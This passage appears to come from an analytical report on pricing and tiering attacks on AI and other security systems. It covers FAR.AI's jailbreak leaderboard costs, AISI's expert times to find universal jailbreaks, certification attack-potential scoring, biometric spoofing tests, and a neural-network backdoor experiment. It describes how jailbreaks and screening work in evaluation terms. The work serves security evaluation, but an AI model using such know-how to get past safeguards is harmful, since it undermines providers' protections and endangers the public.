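| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
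| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screening | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either way | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Timm and colleagues say that the choice of method changes the costs but not the ranking of the models, though it does change the ranking of the domains. The launch announcement lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with a simple average of $24. In the table, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. Near-copies may explain some of the difference, if many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks resembled each other. A company deciding which of Grok's domains to fix first would reach opposite conclusions depending on which calculation it used.

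### How the assumed attacker changes the price

Screening makes Grok about 5 to 7 times cheaper to break, and Gemini 6 to 11 times cheaper. The cost also rose roughly in proportion to sample size, which Timm and colleagues varied from 21 to 441 depending on how finely the attacker needs to distinguish a 75% variant from a better one. They rightly present the dollar figures as a way to compare models, not as the price a real attacker would pay.

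They did not publish a separate price for the expert's variants, but the counts allow a rough comparison. Suppose the screen passes exactly the variants that work, and a share p of an attacker's variants work. The attacker then needs 8/p + 95 attempts on average to find and confirm a working variant, or 103/p without screening. The next table uses the shares of variants that were universal in at least one domain, so it illustrates the effect of expertise but does not give the number of attempts needed for any single domain.

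| Attacker | Attempts, Grok 4.5 | Attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random variants, no screening | 1,635 | 5,722 |
| Random variants, screening | 222 | 539 |
| Expert variants, no screening | 134 | 223 |
| Expert variants, screening | 105 | 112 |

Without screening, expertise cuts the cost of breaking Grok by a factor of 12. With screening, it cuts the cost only about in half, because the attacker uses at least 95 of the attempts to confirm that the jailbreak works. For the same reason, with screening, breaking Gemini costs 2.4 times as much as breaking Grok when the attacker uses random variants, but only 7% more with the expert's variants.

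Many attackers would not need that confirmation. Someone who wants answers to five questions can use a promising variant straight away and try another if it fails. The 103-request test suits an evaluator or a criminal who plans to sell the jailbreak as reliable, but including it overstates the cost for other attackers.

The dollar figures also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the time the red-teamer spent choosing 500 variants. An attacker starting from scratch would have to do this work too.

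### What "more than $14,200" means

When random search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to report a lower limit instead of an estimate. If a share p of all variants works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. After 1,000 failures, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such variants work, so random search would need at least 334 variants per success on average.

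The components allow more than 100 million variants, so if the random sample was representative, 0.3% of them, or about 300,000 jailbreaks, could work in a given domain without contradicting the result.

The limit also applies to the average cost over many searches. Timm and colleagues write that if a jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This is too strong, since a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. If 0.3% of variants work, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100. The limit also grows with the number of variants tested, so 10,000 failures on the same model would make it ten times higher.

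The $14,200 limit also doesn't fit the published formula, which makes the limit depend heavily on screening. If hardly any variants pass the screen, an attacker who screens makes about 8 attempts per variant instead of 103, so the limit should be about 13 times lower, or roughly $1,100. But Timm and colleagues give $14,200 with and without screening, and between $13,900 and $14,200 for every screen length they tried, from 1 request to 30. The formula would give such similar figures only if nearly every variant passed the screen, and on these models nearly every variant should fail it. Timm and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Testing 334 variants on all 103 requests takes about 34,400 attempts, so $14,200 would correspond to a price of 41 cents per attempt for an attacker who never screens.

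The limit is also identical for all four models, although their providers' prices differ. This matters for Grok's biology entry. Applied directly to money, the rule of three means that an evaluator who spends a given sum without success can be 95% confident that the average cost per success is more than a third of that sum. FAR.AI's entire random search on Grok cost about $3,700, so the limit would be only about $1,200 even if all of that had been spent on biology.

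FAR.AI claims that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold, based on comparing the $58 it actually spent per Grok jailbreak with a calculated figure of $14,200. With a limit of $1,100 instead, the demonstrated gap would be about 19-fold. The ranking of the models is much more certain, since no successes in 1,000 is clearly a better result than Gemini's 18 or Grok's 63.

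These limits don't cover adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out because searching against a live model for every variant and request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress.

### How long experts take

AISI's experts revise their attacks as they go, and have found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for AISI in late 2025, Davies reported that the time needed to find one had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. The time also varied by subject, with biological misuse taking 5 hours and other harmful content 10 minutes. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the improvement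 to developers' work on safeguards rather than to more capable models.

The figures for 2026 are similar. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 static variants and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The updates may explain some of that difference, but a static test could easily have missed the weakness AISI found.

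Results for GPT-5.6 show a similar contrast. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, as summarised by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, and AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which one of the leaderboard's authors co-wrote, also mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's cyber entry for that model is ">$14,200". Both results can be correct because the leaderboard entry concerns random search among fixed variants.

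Gleave gave a longer estimate, telling The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI's experts take on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models. The gap between hours and weeks could come from differences in the testers' skill, the domain, the version of the safeguards or what each team counts as universal. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, six hours of work costs $1,200 and two 40-hour weeks cost $16,000, so the choice of estimate matters more than most of the assumptions in the dollar formula.

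Hours measure the skilled part of an attack better than API charges, which don't include the expert's work. An expert can work out from a refusal whether the model itself or a separate filter was responsible, and change the prompt accordingly. Gleave thought that people are still better than automated search at spotting which tricks will work widely.

But hours are harder to reproduce. FAR.AI can run the same 1,500 variants on next year's models, whereas AISI's experts will have learned from this year's. Davies noted that attackers improve along with defences. If the testers became more skilled during those six months, the 42-fold increase understates how much harder the models became to break. "Six hours" could also mean six hours of work by one person or a total of thirty by five people. It also comes from one successful effort, so it doesn't show how much the time would vary between teams.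 A report that uses expert time should state how many people worked on the attack, what experience and tools they had, and how long unsuccessful teams spent before giving up.

Hours of labour also leave out API charges, which can be large when an expert hands part of the search to a program. A well-funded attacker can spend more to finish sooner by running many copies of the program in parallel. Neither measure includes the accounts an attacker loses to bans. Gleave said resellers make it cheap to get around bans, and suggested that providers require a minimum deposit. If the deposit were $50 and the provider kept it after a ban, an attacker who lost 20 accounts would pay an extra $1,000.

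How long a jailbreak lasts also affects how much money and time an attacker needs. Retraining a separate filter is much cheaper and faster than retraining the main model, so a provider that notices a jailbreak can often block it quickly. A jailbreak that takes two weeks to find and works for three days is of little use to someone who needs months of help, but may be enough for someone with a single question. Providers cannot block jailbreaks this way on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so a jailbreak keeps working on every copy already downloaded. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, and the first version of the leaderboard leaves these models out.

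## Rating attackers on a points scale, as product certification does

Queries, dollars and hours each measure only part of an attacker's effort. Organisations that certify the security of smart cards and other devices therefore give points for each kind of effort and call the total the attack potential.

The general method comes from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual of an international scheme for certifying IT products. The standard ISO/IEC 18045 has the same content, as atsec (2024) notes. An evaluator considers five factors:

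- **Elapsed time** covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- **Expertise** is general skill with this type of product or attack.
- **Knowledge** is information about this particular product, from public documents to closely guarded designs.
- **Window of opportunity** is the access to the product that the attack needs.
- **Equipment** is the hardware and software the attacker uses.

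The manual sorts attackers into four levels: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. A product can pass the assessment for Moderate potential despite a known weakness, as long as only an attacker of High potential could exploit it. Certification has used attacker tiers for years, although these tiers combine knowledge with skill, time and equipment.

The score measures how much effort an attack takes, not how likely it is. The manual says it is difficult to work out the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation, unless that motivation is extremely high or low. It also says its example points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators often estimate what it would take to exploit a weakness instead of carrying out the whole attack.

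### The automotive points table

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, includes an example table based on this method. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give its values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
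| Knowledge | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

The sum gives a feasibility rating, and a low sum means an easy attack:

| Sum | Feasibility of the attack |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
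| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

Adding points requires deciding how much each kind of effort counts relative to the others. In this table, needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, while needing six months instead of one adds 13. Other schemes use different weights. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes an earlier automotive method, EVITA, that gives 10 points for up to six months, where this table gives 17. An attack that takes an expert six months with specialised equipment scores 27 in this table and 20 in EVITA, so its feasibility is "very low" in this table and one step higher in EVITA.

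A points scale can also rank attackers who can't be ranked by comparing their knowledge and access separately. The customer with 1,000 queries and the former engineer with the training data would each get a total, and one total would probably be higher. Which one is higher would depend on how many points the table gives for inside knowledge and for limited access.

### One attack, two scores

Suppose a researcher wants to get banned pictures past the image-moderation filter. The researcher uses only public information. Anyone can open an account and upload images, so the window of opportunity is unlimited. The work takes an expert up to a month on rented graphics processors, which we can count as specialised equipment. The researcher then publishes a program that alters any picture in the same way. A follower downloads it and runs it on a laptop.

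| Factor | Discoverer | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month (4) | Up to 1 day (0) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Layman (0) |
| Knowledge | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0) | Unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 14 | 0 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |

The filter is the same in both columns. Its rating changed because someone published a tool, so a points score needs a date and a statement of which attacker it describes.

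The discoverer's rating also depends heavily on how long the work took. A week of work would have given a total of 11 and a feasibility of "high", while five weeks would have given 27 and "very low", skipping "low". Few people could estimate whether an attack nobody has yet developed will take four weeks or five.

Smart card evaluators partly allow for followers. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), they score finding an attack separately from using it, because someone may publish a script. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, makes the same distinction for other security hardware. The smart card evaluators then add the two scores, which is reasonable while the attack is secret but overstates the effort after publication. With the automotive points, the filter attack would score 14 for finding and 0 for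 using, so its total would still be 14 when anyone could carry it out. This is another reason to report the two scores separately.

In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (2009), José Francisco Ruiz Gualda, who worked at an evaluation laboratory, complained that certification had fallen behind real attackers. Ruiz Gualda pointed out that at the two lowest assessment levels, the manual did not expect evaluators to know about attacks from specific conference papers. The 2022 edition keeps this exemption, although it says evaluators may need to search public sources to stay up to date. The exemption would be a poor fit for machine learning, where conference papers are a main source of new attacks and often come with code.

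### The same attack in all four bands

Breier and Hou used attacks on car computers to show how much the score depends on assumptions about the attacker. In one attack, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts a chip while it checks whether its software is genuine, so the car accepts altered software. They assumed the chip had no specific protection against this attack and based their points on published attacks.

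| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Window | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower who owns the car or a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with brief access to someone else's car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low |

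All four attackers use public knowledge, which adds no points. The state of published research changes the total by 16 points and the attacker's access changes it by up to 10, while the "medium" band is only 6 points wide and the "low" band 5. Three of the four attacks Breier and Hou scored got different ratings for different attackers. The fourth, reading data through an open debugging port, is so easy that it was rated "high" for every attacker.

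Some of this variation is legitimate. An owner can do things that a thief with ten minutes cannot, so a tiered report would give them separate rows. It becomes a problem when an analyst picks one row without saying so and presents the result as a property of the chip. Breier and Hou also cite industry analysts who found that people interpret "window of opportunity" very differently, which makes scores inconsistent.

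The standard's two other example methods avoid the inconsistency, but they give every physical attack the same rating, whether the target is an open port or a well-protected chip. One is based only on how remotely the attacker can work, and it rates any attack that needs physical access as "very low". The other uses a formula from a common system for scoring software flaws. Physical attacks can score at most 0.91 on this formula, and any score up to 1.05 counts as "very low".

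Breier and Hou would normally score the follower, because cars stay on the road for more than a decade and attack methods spread. They would also assume the widest access available to anyone who could cause the damage in question. Under their third rule, a component gets no credit for resisting an attack until someone provides evidence. They argue that a "very low" rating is a claim that the component is hard to attack, even if nobody has checked.

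In one of their examples, a car stores its communication keys in a security module, and the attacker tries to work out the keys from the module's power consumption. The supplier has a summary of tests covering this module in the configuration used. The summary supports a total of 27, which gives "very low" feasibility and a risk of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Without it, the total would be 8, the feasibility "high" and the risk 5. Stating that the module contains countermeasures would not change the total, because it doesn't show that they work.

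The evidence a carmaker needs from a supplier depends on the stakes. A supplier's summary is enough for a serious attack confined to one car, unless someone has published an attack on similar components. If a serious attack could spread to other cars or defeat a check that other protections rely on, the carmaker needs test results it can review.

Breier and Hou applied the rules to ten published attacks and found that, if the damage was at least "major", the rules would have required evidence in every case. But all ten attacks had succeeded, so this does not show how often the rules would require expensive tests of components that were already secure. They also have not measured whether different analysts using the rules would reach the same scores.

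### Comparing attacks without adding points

Breier and Hou also describe a way to compare attacks without trading one factor off against another. One attack dominates another if it requires no more of any of the five factors and can cause at least as much damage. For example, reading a secret key through an open debugging port dominates extracting it by measuring power consumption. While the port is open, the carmaker learns little about the overall risk from an expensive test of resistance to power measurement. Once the port is closed, power measurement may become the easiest remaining attack.

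Like the ordering of attackers by knowledge, this leaves some pairs unranked. If one attack takes a layman six months and another takes an expert a day, neither dominates the other. The points table would give them 17 and 6 points. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on those values can report both attacks and let the reader choose between them.

### An attempt to score effort against a neural network

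Breier had earlier tried to measure an attacker's effort directly. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) used a backdoor attack on a neural network that classifies German road signs. A backdoor attack plants altered images in the training data so that the trained network makes the attacker's chosen mistake. When they altered half the training images, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 6%.

They recorded three measures of effort:

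- **Steps:** 21, made up of 10 for what the attacker needs to know, 6 for reaching the goal and 5 for aiming the attack at a chosen label.
- **Time:** 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, including training the network.
- **Computing resources:** 9% of a desktop computer's processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory.

They concluded that steps, seconds and hardware could not yet be combined into one value because no common measure covers them. They reported each separately, alongside a score for the damage.

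A points table avoids this problem by setting in advance how many points each unit gets. Those values may be useful, but they are a convention, not a measurement. Schröder and Breier keep their figures separate, but their count of steps depends on how someone divides up the work, because a step can be as small as choosing a backdoor or as large as training a substitute classifier. None of their three figures measures how hard it would be to get altered images into half of a carmaker's training data, which may be the main obstacle.

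The damage score seems to contain an error. Schröder and Breier say they subtracted each of four accuracy measures from 1 and added the results. Their published measures give 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89, but they report 4.62, which is above the maximum possible score of 4. This doesn't affect their conclusion about effort.

### Fake faces and fingerprints

Laboratories routinely test learned systems for face and fingerprint recognition by attack level. The attacks are mostly presentation attacks, in which someone holds a fake, such as a photograph or a rubber fingerprint, up to the sensor. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that develops login standards and certifies products against them. Version 4.1 of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two programmes, one for the components that unlock devices and accounts, and one for services that compare a selfie with an identity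 document.

FIDO uses a simplified version of attack potential. It assumes that attackers have public knowledge and easy access, since they can buy the product, so it rates attacks only on time, expertise, equipment and the difficulty of getting the victim's face or fingerprint data.

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 1 day | Layman | Standard | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen |
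| B | Under 7 days | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video of the victim |
| C | Over 7 days | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face |

An attack belongs to level B or C if any one factor reaches that level. FIDO therefore doesn't have to decide how much time is equivalent to a given amount of expertise. The drawback is that a single demanding requirement can put an attack in level C, even if everything else about it is easy.

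A laboratory tests six types of level A attack and eight of level B. Changing the material, the recipe or even the model of printer makes a new type. For each type, the laboratory makes a fake of each of 15 people and tries it 10 times, giving 150 tries per type and 2,100 in all. It does not test level C. The product must stay within these limits:

| Programme | Successful tries allowed per type | Allowed over all types |
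|---|---|---|
| Login component, lower levels | 15% (22 of 150) | No separate limit |
| Login component, higher levels | 7% (10 of 150) | No separate limit |
| Selfie and identity document | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

These are rates per try, with limits on repeated attempts switched off for the test. If each try independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker with five tries would succeed about 30% of the time. But all ten successes in 150 tries could have come from a fake of one person, while the other 14 people were never impersonated. Reporting how many of the 15 people the laboratory impersonated would distinguish these cases.

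The boundaries between levels change as tools spread. FIDO added deepfake videos to levels A and B in 2023. A video that a cheap, widely available tool makes from a single photograph is now level A, while one that needs more sophisticated software is level C. FIDO expects to revise the levels as information about attacks spreads. It does not score discovering an attack separately from using it.

### Tests with a budget and a deadline

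iBeta, an accredited American testing laboratory, has a similar scheme with its own levels. It defines them by what its testers may use:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 hours per person or attack type | 2 to 4 days per person or attack type | 7 days per attack type, 4 days per person |
| Tester's experience | None | At least 1 earlier test of this kind | At least 10 earlier tests and 16 hours of research |
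| Materials | Up to $30 | Up to $300, such as a resin or latex mask | Hyper-realistic masks and specially arranged surroundings |
| Successful attacks allowed | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Genuine users wrongly rejected | Up to 15% | Up to 15% | Up to 10% |

iBeta introduced Level 3 in June 2025, at first only for faces. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, the laboratory bought custom masks from around the world and had artists make fakes that imitate the movements some systems ask for. Testers can adjust the lighting and surroundings to suit the product. iBeta's published letters show that Yoti, Incode and Shufti Pro passed Level 3 between January and April 2026.

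The limits on successful attacks loosen as the attacks get harder, so a 5% result at Level 3 isn't necessarily worse than a 1% result at Level 2. iBeta's levels also don't match FIDO's. iBeta's Level 2 allows 1% of attacks to succeed, while FIDO's level B allows 7% or 15% for each attack type. A buyer needs to know which organization's level a product passed and which attacks the test included.

These tiers are testable partly because an outsider can check whether a mask cost more than $300 or whether a tester had taken part in ten earlier tests. The number of earlier tests is a workable stand-in for skill, which most definitions of attackers on language models leave out. Both schemes also fix the pass mark in advance, and iBeta's letters name the product version. iBeta's limit on wrongly rejected users matters too, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack.

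A pass still supports only a limited claim. If none of 150 attacks with one type of fake succeeds at Level 1, the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 2%, assuming the attempts are independent. The result applies only to that type of fake and that version of the product. iBeta uses volunteers who pose for photographs or sit for face casts. This gives better fakes but leaves out the work of getting a victim's data. FIDO counts that work when it assigns levels, and it excludes moulds made by pressing a willing person's finger into silicone.

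FIDO requires laboratories to send the developer the recipes and materials for the fakes well in advance. The developer could train the system on those recipes, which would weaken the test. FIDO partly addresses this by having the laboratory tailor four of the eight level B types to the product's technology. At iBeta, a company can retry twice after failing the preparatory review and once after failing the test. iBeta publishes letters only with the company's consent, so readers can't tell from its list how often products fail.

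The largest gap is injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a stored image or deepfake video into the system. FIDO leaves these out of its attack tests. For selfie services, the company must document its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documentation. Under Breier and Hou's rule, such documentation would earn no credit. FIDO says that later versions may include trial attacks.

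This gap could make the tested levels less relevant to an attacker. If injecting a deepfake takes no more time, skill, equipment or access than making a silicone mask, attackers can use injection instead, and resistance to masks does little to protect the service. Injection may also be easier to repeat. Someone who copies a published mask attack still has to make a mask of each victim, while someone who downloads a published injection tool may need little more than the victim's photograph.

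## Weighting the tiers by likelihood and loss

An attack potential score doesn't show how many people will try an attack or how much damage they would do. A company that wants to know what attacks will cost needs three quantities for each tier:

expected loss = sum over tiers of (attempts per year × success rate × loss per success)

The tests described so far measure only the success rate. The evaluator has to estimate likelihood and loss from evidence about attackers and the business, and usually expresses them as risk weights, meaning each tier's share of expected attacks or expected loss.

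### Two models for the moderation filter

Suppose the company with the image-moderation filter has to choose between two models, A and B (not the classifiers A and B from the earlier example). It expects 100,000 attempts a year to get a banned image through. All the figures are invented.

| Tier | Share of attempts | A fails | B fails | Images through A | Images through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
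| 1. Shared tricks | 80% | 2% | 8% | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 2. 1,000 queries | 17% | 10% | 15% | 1,700 | 2,550 |
| 3. Known design | 2.5% | 45% | 30% | 1,125 | 750 |
| 4. Full weights | 0.5% | 95% | 60% | 475 | 300 |
| All tiers | 100% | 4.9% | 10.0% | 4,900 | 10,000 |

B is better in the worst case, because it fails 60% of the time against an attacker with the weights, while A fails 95% of the time. But A would let through about half as many images. If each of those images costs the company $50, the expected loss is $245,000 a year with A and $500,000 with B.

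The order depends on both the weights and the losses. Leaving out tier 4 and keeping the other shares in proportion, A fails on 4.45% of attempts and B on 9.75%. If a share w of all attempts has white-box strength, the two models are equally good when

95w + 4.45(1 − w) = 60w + 9.75(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 13%. That is 26 times the assumed 0.5%, so the company can choose A without knowing the true share at all precisely, as long as it is confident that the share is well below 13%. The order also reverses if a tier 4 success costs more than about 30 times as much as any other. That could happen if the people who steal a model's weights are also the ones with the most harmful images to spread.

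The average is a poor check on the white-box test. A's failure rate in tier 4 must be between 45%, its tier 3 rate, and 100%, and across that range the average rises only from 4.65% to 4.93%. An evaluator who published only the average could run a weak white-box attack and hardly anyone would notice.

Weights taken from past losses can also mislead, because a tier's share of past losses already includes its success rate against the model running at the time. Multiplying that share by a success rate counts the factor twice. For example, attackers with the model weights make 0.5% of the attempts but account for 9.7% of the successes against A and 3% of those against B. To weight by loss, the evaluator should multiply each tier's attempts by its loss per success.

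### Averages over perturbations

Some robustness research uses a different average, taken over the possible changes to an input (perturbations) instead of over attackers. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, note that researchers mostly measure either the average loss over random changes or the loss from the worst permitted change. One formula covers both extremes and everything between them:

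(average over changes δ of loss(δ)^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst one matters. Suppose 1% of the permitted changes fool a classifier, each with a loss of 1, and the rest have a loss of 0. The formula gives 0.01 for q = 1, 0.1 for q = 2 and 0.63 for q = 10, and approaches 1 as q increases further.

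Rice and colleagues think people probably want a measure between the worst case and the average over random changes, because the worst change may be extremely rare while random changes miss small but real weak spots. However, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) points out that the value of q has no clear relationship to how robust the resulting classifier is, so it is hard to justify choosing q = 10 over q = 5.

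In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the dangerous changes around every image. A strong attack will still find one of the remaining 1%, so worst-case accuracy is 0%, the same as with no defence. Their alternative measure, adversarial sparsity, confines the attack to a randomly placed part of the region of permitted changes and enlarges that part until the attack succeeds. The larger this part has to be, the fewer dangerous changes there probably are. By this measure, most of the defences that strong attacks had already broken did not reduce the number of dangerous changes at all.

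Neither measure includes information about who attacks. If 1% of perturbations work on each image, an attacker who picks one at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one who can follow the gradients may succeed nearly every time. If 90% of attempts are random and 10% follow the gradients, the average success rate is about 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. An average over perturbations can supply the 1% success rate, but not the share of attempts made by each kind of attacker.

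### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

Training a model to be robust usually costs some ordinary accuracy, so a company needs to know how much it should be willing to give up. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one using five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
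- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- p is the fraction of all inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

In their equation, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models cost the same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

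If both kinds of error cause the same loss, this simplifies to Ap = z. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. In 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model would make 495 errors on the 9,900 benign inputs and fail on all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors, the same number as a robust model with 94.05% accuracy.

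Equal costs are rarely realistic, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest borrower may pay it back, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Solving the equation for z gives

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

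If errors caused by attacks cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones, the tolerable loss in accuracy rises from 0.95 points to 0.95/1.99, or about 48 points. A robust model that was wrong more than half the time would then break even with the ordinary one, although attacks still make up only 1% of inputs. A company could therefore estimate the attack rate carefully and still choose the wrong model because it misjudged the cost of a successful attack.

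The preprint's simplified equation for unequal costs has cₙ where it should have cₙz. As written, it would give Ap = 1 for equal costs instead of Ap = z. The version that Raff and colleagues published in 2025 repeats the error, but the equal-cost result and the 94.05% are correct in both.

A tiered report makes it possible to drop the assumption that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If s is the ordinary model's measured failure rate under attack and r is the robust model's, the break-even point becomes

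z = (cₐ/cₙ) × (p/(1 − p)) × (s − r)

In Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points and reduced failures under transfer attack from 100% to 31.2%. If errors on ordinary and attacked inputs are equally harmful, it is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs. PubDef lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points and reduced failures to 11.4%, so it is worthwhile when attacks exceed about 0.2% of inputs. If every attacker can send 1,000 queries, PubDef's threshold rises to about 2%.

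Robust training also costs money. If all errors cost the same, the robust model saves Ap − z errors per input. If z is 0.5 points in the first example, the model saves 4.5 errors per 1,000 inputs. At $10 an error, an extra $100,000 of training would pay for itself after about 2.2 million inputs. If z is larger than Ap, the robust model makes more errors overall, and the training never pays for itself.

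Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They also write that robustness brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their own formula implies the opposite, since Ap − z rises with A. Their conclusion really depends on p being small, and they support that with a grid of attack types and access levels:

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
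|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (tampering with training data) | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion (extracting the model or its training data) | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion (altering inputs to cause errors) | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

A "realistic" attack has a reasonable chance of succeeding in practice, and robustness is an important defence against it. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely to happen unless the company is negligent. Companies can handle a "solvable" attack with existing tools, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to what a system reveals. An "impractical" attack requires information that is too expensive for the attacker to get because so much is needed.

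The entries are the researchers' own judgements about an average company. They argue that someone with as much access as a white-box attacker usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead.

This reasoning fails for some products. Because anyone could install the antivirus program Cylance at home, someone was able to reverse-engineer it, find text that its whitelist treated as a sign of harmless software, and show that adding the text to malware got it past the detector. Raff and colleagues class this as white-box evasion and say that robust machine learning was one of the only viable remedies.

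They make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. They also expect that if a company fixes only its other weaknesses, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option. An "impractical" label, and the near-zero weight that goes with it, can therefore go out of date.

### Where the weights come from

Incident records include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and surveys like the one by Grosse and colleagues measure who has access rather than who attacks. A company can get somewhat better evidence by auditing its own system. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully labelling a random sample of predictions by hand, which puts an upper limit on p.

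If none of 3,000 sampled inputs is an attack, the rule of three puts p below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming the labellers can recognise an attack. For a 95% accurate model, this would justify giving up less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy if errors on attacked and clean inputs caused equal losses, but could justify up to 8.6 points if errors on attacked inputs caused 100 times the loss. The audit also gives only a total across tiers, not a figure for each one.

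Without data, people have to rely on judgement, and a formula can make that judgement look like measurement. Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*, adapt an equation for estimating the number of alien civilisations. They multiply seven factors and call the product the number of successful attacks on a model, which is 14.4 for the language model T5 and 5.81 for GPT-3.

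One factor in the formula is the size of the organisation behind the model, measured by the number of authors on its paper. Another factor is zero for any unpublished model, so the formula predicts no attacks on it, even if the public can query it. No factor represents the number of attackers. Kalin and colleagues present the formula as a way to think about risk, and they ask how anyone would quantify the factors and what happens when attackers change their behaviour.

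Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made a much more careful attempt. Their subject is criminals and states that use AI to attack other organisations, so AI is the attacker's tool and not the target. The structure is the same as that of a weighted tiered report, except that they split attempts into two factors:

risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

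The study models nine scenarios and grades the attackers by capability, from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Examples include OC1 phishing, OC3 ransomware attacks on small businesses and OC5 espionage. The starting values came from threat intelligence and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model.

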